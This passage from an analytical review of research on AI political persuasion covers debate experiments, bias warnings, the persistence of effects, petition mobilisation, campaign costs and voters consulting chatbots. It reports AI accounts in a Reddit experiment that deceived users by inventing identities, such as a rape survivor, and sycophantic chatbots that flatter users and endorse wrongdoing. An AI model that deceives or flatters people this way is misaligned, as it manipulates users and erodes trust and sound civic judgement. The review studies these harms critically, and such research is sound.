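A larger study with newer models gives weaker support to the same conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments collected 507 human judgements, and each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect later answers.

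After a debate, the share of correct human answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no clear change. But the debate group started 10 points lower and had more errors to correct, so the difference in gains probably overstates debate's advantage. On related questions, accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues' test gave no evidence of a real increase (*p* = 1.0), although they suggest that the benefit carried over.

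They also used language models as judges, with mixed results. In one set-up, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Researchers who use AI models as stand-ins for voters should therefore be wary, since a model may respond to a debate quite differently from a person.

### Facts are easier to referee than values

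The questions debated about COVID-19 and technology had correct answers. An honest debater could cite a study that supported the truth, and the dishonest one had to explain it away. A dispute over the road charge includes some questions like that, such as whether traffic fell during the trial. But no study can settle whether cleaner air is worth charging shift workers £5 a day. Both advocates can be truthful about that, so neither has the advantage that the honest debater had in these experiments.

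The measure of success is also different, because nobody can score a voter's final position on the road charge as right or wrong. Researchers could instead check whether voters' factual beliefs became more accurate or whether their positions came to fit their own values better, though neither measure would show which side gained support. Sniderman and Theriault found that people's positions fit their values better when they heard both frames.

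Party loyalty also gives people a reason to resist even good evidence on political questions. A person who had never thought about supersonic aircraft loses nothing by changing an answer. An AI might therefore convert fewer people in politics, which would leave its opponent fewer conversions to prevent. I expect the asymmetry between true and false claims to carry over to the factual parts of a political argument, but these experiments provide little evidence about the rest.

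### When the persuadee argues back

Some experiments let the person being persuaded reply. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue about subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own view and others had to argue against it. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, either as an adversary in a debate or as a partner in a discussion. A comparison group of 58 wrote an essay alone.

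People who defended their own view against the chatbot still moved towards its side. They moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who wrote an essay defending their view, and 0.20 further than people who argued against their own view with the chatbot.

People who defended their own view showed no significant difference in outcomes between debating the chatbot and discussing with it. But among people who argued against their own view, feelings towards the two political camps moved closer together after a discussion than after a debate. People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up less supportive of democratic norms than the corresponding essay writers. There were so few essay writers and so many outcomes that any single comparison with the essay writers is weak evidence.

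In Salvi and colleagues' debates, by contrast, people tended to move away from their opponent's position. Sides were assigned at random, so many people argued for a position they didn't hold, and they may have persuaded themselves of it. People who defend what they already believe have less room to move further in that direction.

Outside the laboratory, someone may talk to a chatbot and then to another person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced. Those who had the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most, although they also trusted it less. The experiment shows that a chatbot's influence can carry into a later conversation between people, but not whether a human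 reply would have undone that influence, because the human partner wasn't instructed to rebut the chatbot.

### Attacking the messenger

Political opponents often answer an argument by attacking its source, and attacking a chatbot takes much less effort than replying to each of its conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this kind of attack with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of one such belief over three rounds of conversation.

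Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can be biased, with no direction mentioned. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Message beforehand | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
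|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Lighter warning of bias against own party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning of bias against own party | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the stronger warning's effect runs from 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also cut the share of people who abandoned the belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both warnings had a larger effect than the general message about bias, which suggests that the accusation of partisanship accounted for the difference. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, and there was little sign that they had simply stopped listening.

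Nearly three-quarters of the measured change remained despite the warning. The true percentage reduction may be somewhat larger, because the experiment had no comparison group that went without a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for holding a belief, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation itself produced a change of 1.00 point, and the warning reduced it by 0.34 points, or 34%.

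The experiment doesn't establish how the warning would affect AI's lead over human advocates, because people also discount what human partisans say. A canvasser's party T-shirt, for example, serves as a similar warning. The warning might reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more if part of its appeal is that people think it is neutral. Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them would be a different warning, because a system can be biased without being meant to persuade, or the reverse.

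### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. For months, the researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared human, more than 1,700 comments in total. They did not tell the forum's users, and its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

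The researchers counted deltas and varied the replies. Some replies used personal details, such as age, gender and politics, that another model had guessed from the poster's history. According to an unpublished draft, the AI won deltas at roughly three to six times the human rate.

Critics objected mostly to the lack of consent and the deception. None of the users had agreed to take part, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. In some replies, the AI invented a personal history to support its argument. One account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users had confided in these accounts and argued with them, believing they belonged to real people. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

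The draft's headline figure deserves little weight, even apart from the ethics. It has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't check which posts or human comments went into the comparison. The researchers could randomise which kind of AI reply a post received, but they couldn't randomly assign posters to read a human reply instead. The human rate is also easy to beat because the forum's human comments include hasty one-liners and late replies that the poster may never have read. Finally, a delta is one person's public gesture, and it doesn't measure how far the poster moved or what silent readers thought.

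Another difficulty is that the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so most of the humans competing with the AI were pushing the poster in the same direction. Only the poster regularly defended the original view. Even a flawless version of the experiment would have compared AI with humans arguing the same side, and would not have shown how AI does against a rival advocate.

### Crossing the advocate with the reply

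None of the experiments above can show whether AI's advantage over people shrinks when the other side can reply. Some have an AI opponent but no human advocate, and others have both AI and human advocates but no opposing case. *This House Debates AI* put a model and a human on opposite sides, but it mainly recorded who won.

A direct test needs four randomly assigned groups, or cells. The advocate is either a human or an AI, and either nobody replies or a human opponent does. In the notation used earlier, E is the AI's effect minus the human's, so the interaction is the difference between two values of E:

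I = E(no reply) − E(reply)

I = (Y_AI,none − Y_human,none) − (Y_AI,reply − Y_human,reply)

Each Y is a cell's average final attitude, adjusted for initial answers. In the invented town, the averages without an opponent were 60 for AI and 57 for the human, and both were 52 with an opponent, so I = (60 − 57) − (52 − 52) = 3 points. I is positive when the opponent's reply reduces AI's lead and negative when the reply increases it.

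The interaction takes more people to measure than either lead, because it depends on four uncertain averages instead of two. If each cell has *n* people and attitudes have a standard deviation of σ after adjustment, each average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The variances of independent averages add up even when the averages are subtracted, so

standard error of I = √(4σ²/*n*) = 2σ/√*n*

The same 80% chance of detection as before requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × 2σ/√*n* and solving gives

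*n* per cell ≈ 31.4σ²/δ²

With σ = 15, detecting an interaction of 2 points takes 31.4 × 225/4 ≈ 1,766 people per cell, or about 7,064 in total. A simple two-group comparison would need half as many people per group.

A smaller study could still answer the question that matters most to an election, which is whether AI has any lead over a human advocate once an opponent replies. It would need only the two cells with an opponent, and detecting a 2-point lead would take about 883 people in each, or 1,766 altogether. A clear interaction doesn't settle this question, because a lead could fall from 6 points to 3 and still be important. The interaction also doesn't measure proportional change. If a reply halved every advocate's effect, AI's 10 points would become 5 and the human's 7 would become 3.5, giving an interaction of 1.5 points even though both effects fell by the same proportion.

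Under the averaging rule from the start of this discussion, a human advocate who moves people from 50 to 57 has a weight of about 0.64, compared with 1 for the AI. Against an opponent as skilled as the human advocate, the human would leave support at 50.0 and the AI would leave it at 53.1. The reply would therefore reduce what each advocate achieves, but the AI's lead would stay at about 3 points. For the lead to disappear, the opponent would have to damage the AI's arguments more than the human's, perhaps because the AI makes more false claims.

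The rules of the debate will affect whether the opponent can answer the AI's claims. At full speed, the AI in the 2026 contest made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters typed about 34 words a minute. An opponent typing at that pace could answer only a handful. Equal word limits would give the opponent a fairer chance to respond, while unrestricted chat would be closer to an argument online. Both formats are worth testing, because if the AI led only in unrestricted chat, that would mean it wins by saying more than an opponent can answer.

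A few other choices would keep the comparison clean:

- The same opponents should face human and AI advocates, without knowing which is which, so that differences in the opponents' skill cancel out.
- Each advocate should argue for the proposal in half the conversations and against it in the other half.
- In the cells without a reply, neutral text should fill the opponent's turns, so that adding an opponent doesn't also change the length of the session.
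- A separate group should have a neutral chat as a baseline.

Cost may be the main obstacle. With 1,766 people per cell, the two human-advocate cells need 3,532 human performances and the two reply cells need another 3,532. At 14 minutes each and the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers, these performances would cost about £230,000, before any payments to participants. Using an AI opponent would halve that cost, but the study would then test AI's lead in a debate against another AI.

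### AI on both sides, and unequal exposure

Both sides may well use chatbots. Even if their effects on average opinion cancel out, they could still change how well people understand the issue. Two AI advocates might bring up more relevant facts and help people connect the issue to their values, or they might make more claims than people could weigh. Results from the COVID-19 debates support the first possibility for factual questions. To find out which holds for political questions, a researcher would need to compare debates between two AIs with debates between two humans, and measure what people learned and how many changed position in each direction.

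Two chatbots that would tie in any debate can still shift a town's average opinion if one reaches more people than the other. Suppose each side has a chatbot that moves the people who talk to it 10 points towards that side, and the effects cancel for anyone who talks to both. One reaches 30% of residents and the other reaches 10%, independently of each other. Then 27% talk only to the first, 7% talk only to the second, and 3% talk to both. Average support across the town moves by 0.27 × 10 − 0.07 × 10 = 2 points towards the first chatbot's side.

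## Do the effects last, change behaviour and reach voters?

The example of two rival chatbots took their unequal reach as given and left out what happens after people talk to them. The 2-point shift can affect a vote only if it lasts until polling day and people act on their changed opinions.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

Researchers measure persistence by asking participants the attitude question again later and comparing the treated and control groups as before. They divide the later effect by the immediate one to get the share that lasted.

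When Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again a month after the conversations about the US presidential election, about a third of the effect remained, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) followed up five weeks after an experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, which also included a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. The longest gap was in the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, where Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the persuadees again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

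| Persuader | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for Harris and Trump | 1 month | 2.9 points (gap between the two) | about 1 point | about a third |
| GPT-4o on British issues | 1 month | not comparable | not comparable | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tuition | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 | 57% |
| Video of a teacher on tuition | 5 weeks | 0.35 on a five-point scale | 0.20 | 56% |
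| AI in the 2026 contest | 5–10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Humans in the 2026 contest | 5–10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

How much of the effect lasted depends partly on the measure. The 57% for Claude comes from the average of three questions about benefits for immigrants. On the tuition question alone, the rise in the share of supporters fell from about 13 to about 5 percentage points, so only about 38% of that rise lasted.

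Much of a shift in opinion seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part lasts. If the shift faded at a constant rate and 40% remained after one month, only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months, far less than the 2026 figure of 14%. The 40% and 14% figures come from different models and issues, so they aren't points on a single curve, but together they suggest this pattern. A campaign would therefore get more from a conversation in the last week than from one in the summer.

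AI's lead over people also shrank, from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that human persuasion fades faster. If 14% of the human effect had lasted, as with AI, about 1.0 pp would have remained, which is well inside the interval for the remaining human effect (−1.1 to 1.9).

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 pp that remained. The other 11 pp could have been real persuasion that wore off or participants being polite, and a later survey can't distinguish between the two.

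### Who comes back

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the September survey, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a flattering analysis. A bigger worry is that only 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments (about 69%) answered again. This loss of participants can bias the result, just as dropping out of a conversation can.

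An invented case shows how this can create an effect from nothing. A chatbot talks to 1,000 residents of the road-charge town and another 1,000 have a neutral chat. Everyone starts at 50. Ten months later, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, half of each group has drifted up to 60 and half down to 40, so the true effect is zero. In the neutral group, 70% of both halves come back, and they average 50. In the chatbot group, people who have turned against the charge remember the sales pitch with some irritation. Only 60% of them return, compared with 80% of those who now support it. The average among those who return is

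(400 × 60 + 300 × 40) / 700 ≈ 51.4.

The survey would show a lasting effect of 1.4 percentage points. Comparing overall return rates would reveal nothing because the rate was 70% in both groups, and adjusting for first answers would not help because everyone gave the same first answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans. AI also kept its lead over humans when they reweighted the returning sample and when they calculated bounds like the Lee bounds described earlier. They calculated the immediate effects in the table from the same conversations they followed up, so the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 pp does not come from comparing different people. The AI's remaining effect over a neutral chat is less certain than the fall, because its interval starts at 0.4 pp and a bias the size of the invented one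 would remove most of the effect.

The charity experiment also had a follow-up, about four and a half months after people talked to Claude or a canvasser. They received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. People who had talked to Claude gave an estimated 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

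### From opinions to signatures

A chatbot that gets someone to donate or sign a petition on the spot has succeeded even if that person later changes their mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots can prompt such actions, in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 talked with people for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

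| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed a donation to the organisation behind the petition instead of another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (up to 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

The result for clicks is no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. The signing results hold up whichever petition is left out. They are similar to, and often larger than, the effects of door-to-door canvassing and direct messages on petition signing in earlier experiments, but those experiments vary so much that the comparison is rough.

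The AI changed both attitudes and actions, but the versions that changed attitudes most did not tend to change actions most. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Attitude scores would have been almost useless to a campaign trying to choose the chatbot that would collect more signatures.

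Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. A correlation of 0.05 from 15 data points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.55, and one of 0.18 from eight data points with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, so there was little variation to correlate with attitudes.

The randomised instructions provide more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points respectively). In the second, focusing on facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got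 more signatures, as did starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. Letting the model combine all the strategies got the most.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuading people differs from mobilising them. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament may need a reason to sign now rather than more facts about warheads. Lin and colleagues' US chatbots likewise affected how likely people said they were to vote only among supporters of the candidate the chatbot was promoting.

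AI's lead over human advocates in changing attitudes is therefore a poor guide to its lead in prompting action. The extra claims that may explain the lead on attitudes don't seem to produce more signatures. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI gets more signatures than people do. The charity experiment did have human persuaders, and AI outperformed them, but the experiment's instructions called for information about what a donation achieves instead of facts about the issue.

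Signing a petition at home right after a conversation is much easier than voting weeks later. Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to sit through the conversation.

### Receiving a message before accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person first has to receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. Nearly every experiment on AI persuasion pays people to complete the first step and measures only the second. For a whole electorate, a simple version of the idea is

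average shift = share of voters who receive the message × effect on those who do.

Suppose 50,000 people can vote on the road charge. The campaign in favour has a chatbot that moves anyone who talks to it by 10 pp, and a short video that moves viewers by 1 pp. The video plays before other videos that people want to watch, so 60% of voters see it. To talk to the chatbot, people must accept an invitation to discuss road pricing, and 1% do.

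- Video: 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 pp
- Chatbot: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 pp

The video's total effect for the campaign is six times the chatbot's, even though the video is only a tenth as persuasive. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would take a remarkable technical advance and would raise its total effect to 0.2 percentage points. At its current persuasiveness, the chatbot would match the video if 6% of voters talked to it.

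Tappin and his co-authors on the 2026 contest make this argument about digital content in general. Hackenburg and colleagues write that exposure varies far more from one piece of content to another than persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. The most persuasive chatbot in their earlier British experiments was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary one, whereas one political video can easily reach a thousand times as many people as another. They add that the long text conversations in their experiments are hard to reproduce when voters aren't paid to take part. Vargiu and Nai similarly argue that people outside experiments can ignore a chatbot and hear plenty of competing messages.

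### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps by dividing the cost of getting one person to receive the message by the effect they expected to remain about a month later. In their experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video had each raised support for lower tuition by about 5 percentage points at that point.

They based the cost of ordinary campaigning on YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. They assumed that a real advertisement would have an effect of 0.05 percentage points, only 1% of the video's effect on people paid to pay attention. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

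To find people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then $1. They also worked out what it would cost to recruit people on Prolific.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or showing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
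| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect by 99% and didn't cut the chatbot's. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world. The lowest answer was 1%, which they used, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost $341 per persuaded voter through Prolific. Even if the chatbot's effect isn't cut, the video is cheaper than the Prolific chatbot if it keeps more than about 2.1% of its own.

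Treating the two groups differently is partly fair, because someone who chooses to type to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta engaged less than the paid participants, and they counted anyone who typed one message as having had a full conversation. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Newer chatbots would improve the figure only somewhat. In the August 2025 experiment, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a shorter video on this tuition question. If the larger effect lasted equally well, it would cut their cost by a third.

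Finding enough people is harder than paying for them. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote two or more messages to the chatbot, or 0.9%. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to every one of them would yield 5,500 extra supporters at most. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults might yield 57,000, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube advertising, but only with the undiscounted effect and if a campaign's advertisement drew as many people as the university's had. Chen and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that ordinary advertising was much easier to scale up, and that this could change as more people use chatbots. (Their "persuaded voter" is one more person who agrees with a policy in a survey, not one more vote.)

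### Voters who start the conversation

Campaigns may have trouble getting people to talk to a chatbot, but many people already do so without being asked. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot for the 2026 midterm elections with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote, then helped him compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Voters like him complete the "receive" step on their own, so no one has to pay to reach them.

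The midterm figures show how common this was, but neither they nor the experiments above measure a change in votes.

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for election information. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among those 50 and older. Of the 8%, three-quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 71% were checking things they had heard elsewhere. Two in five, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

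Researchers at Yale University studied about 2,500 people in the 35 states with Senate races, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week, and let them question ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in their own way during October. According to *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When people asked for a choice without describing their own views, only Grok recommended someone with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. Once people had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

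The 36% applies to regular chatbot users who had joined a study about elections, so it isn't an estimate for voters in general. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or favoured one party. They noticed that the questions a chatbot asks influence what people reveal about themselves, and therefore which candidate it recommends.

Pew's numbers imply a rough upper limit on the effect of such advice. If the 3% of adults who wanted suggestions all moved 10 points towards the same party, average opinion would move by about 0.3 points. That could decide a close race, and the share might be higher among people who vote. But a shift of that size requires the advice to push everyone the same way, and a chatbot that matches candidates to each user's views will move some people left and others right. A consistent push would have to come from a political lean in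 the model, so the company that built it would have the influence, rather than a campaign.

National averages may also hide where the advice matters most. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for less prominent contests, which get little news coverage. Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on an obscure ballot measure than on the presidential race, so voters who rely on chatbots for these contests may be the easiest to persuade.

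A chatbot can also keep someone from voting, without persuading them of anything, by giving them wrong information about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbot products by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of the voting questions and ChatGPT on a tenth. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the testing used a developer connection that may have bypassed some safeguards. The nonprofit said it found similar results when it ran its own comparison with the ordinary website.

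### Campaigns that text back

Campaigns can use text messages to start conversations with voters without advertising for them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and that volunteers already use special platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. If AI replaced the volunteers, their number would no longer limit how many conversations a campaign could hold at once.

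Public evidence that campaigns do this is still limited. Hackenburg and colleagues' sources include a July 2026 NPR story about AI in political texting and a case study by a company called Convos about its own work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Because Convos was describing its own work, the case study is not an independent measurement of how many voters replied or what they did afterwards.

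The method's cost-effectiveness would depend largely on the reply rate. Suppose a text costs 3 cents, the AI's side of a conversation costs 5 cents (Chen and colleagues' figure), and a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. If 2% of recipients start a conversation, each conversation costs $1.55 and each persuaded voter costs $31. If only 0.5% do, each persuaded voter costs $121, more than Chen and colleagues' most pessimistic estimate for a YouTube advertisement.

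## Does a chatbot that agrees with its user also shift opinion?

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use a general-purpose one that no campaign controls. It can still change opinion without anyone promoting a position, because chatbots tend to agree with, flatter or validate their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. After talking to one, a resident who mildly favours the road charge and a neighbour who mildly opposes it might both hold their views more strongly.

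Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give a simple example. A user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming answer, and so will a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. They put this down partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of training that works roughly as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer.
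2. A reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score.
3. The company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

If people like being agreed with, the reward model learns that preference along with their preference for clear and accurate answers. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose that people choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. Agreement is then worth ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points of score. If a more accurate answer would win 55% of the time on its merits, its accuracy is worth only 0.20 points. An agreeable answer therefore beats a more accurate one about 55% of the time, and training favours it, although nobody at the company intended that.

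### Measuring a shift in two directions

Sycophancy, like a balanced debate, can change many people's opinions without changing the average. Suppose 500 residents of the road-charge town start at 30 and another 500 start at 70. If an agreeable chatbot moves the first group to 25 and the second to 75, everyone's opinion has shifted by 5 points, but the average is still 50.

| Measure | Before | After |
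|---|---|---|
| Average support | 50 | 50 |
| Share in favour | 50% | 50% |
| Average distance from 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 25 |
| Gap between the two sides | 40 | 50 |

The average stays at 50 only because the sides are equal in size. If 70% of residents had started in favour, average support would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, and a researcher might have concluded that the chatbot was promoting the charge.

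The most direct measure is the change signed by the person's starting side:

signed change = *s* × (after − before),

where *s* is 1 for people who started above 50 and −1 for people who started below it. Everyone in the example scores +5. Extreme first answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway, so if a control group scores −1, the chatbot's effect is 6 points.

Attitude extremity, usually the distance from the midpoint of the scale, is similar to signed change but misses people who switch sides. If the midpoint is 50, someone who goes from 70 to 30 has a signed change of −40 but is exactly as extreme as before. The standard deviation of attitudes doesn't require knowing where anyone started, but it can rise without any sycophancy. If everyone starts at 50 and a campaign's chatbot moves half of them to 60, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 5.

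A person can stay at 70 on the opinion scale but become much more certain, which may make them harder for a later opponent to persuade. Studies therefore need to ask about certainty separately. An agreeable chatbot might also make people less willing to hear the other side. Researchers can test this by letting participants choose between an agreeable and a challenging chatbot for their next conversation, or between articles for and against their view.

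### Chatbots told to agree or disagree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The chatbot had instructions to validate the views of one group and question those of another, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 with 1,019 people and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

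*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. According to the abstract, the disagreeable chatbot lowered both extremity and certainty, though Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it lowered neither. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. These results therefore show the effect of telling a chatbot to agree, but provide no clear evidence that the ordinary product makes people more extreme.

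The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots supported or challenged participants either with facts or without them. People who talked with an agreeable chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked with a disagreeable one when the chatbots used facts, but there was no detectable difference when they didn't. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Sycophantic chatbots therefore seem to shift opinion by choosing facts that suit the user, which fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade largely through the information they provide. However, with perhaps 240 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of validation.

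People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, warnings about partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so a chatbot that seems unbiased may be more persuasive. Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to interact with them.

A chatbot that disagrees with its user may not moderate everyone's views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from particular political values. An exploratory analysis of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were easier to convince, and that some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This is a reason to report results separately for people who start with moderate views and people who start with extreme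 ones.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known study of sycophancy concerns quarrels rather than politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 language models' answers to 11,587 messages with human judgements. Some of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time.

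The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", seems to be in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and a chart reproduced by The Decoder shows individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above that. The models averaged about 87% on those requests, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

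Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares people who got the sycophantic response with those who got the non-sycophantic one.

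| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These outcomes resemble certainty and willingness to hear the other side, so a similar effect in politics is plausible. But someone deciding whether to apologise to a sister has usually heard only one account of the quarrel from the chatbot, while a voter has probably heard the arguments against their party many times.

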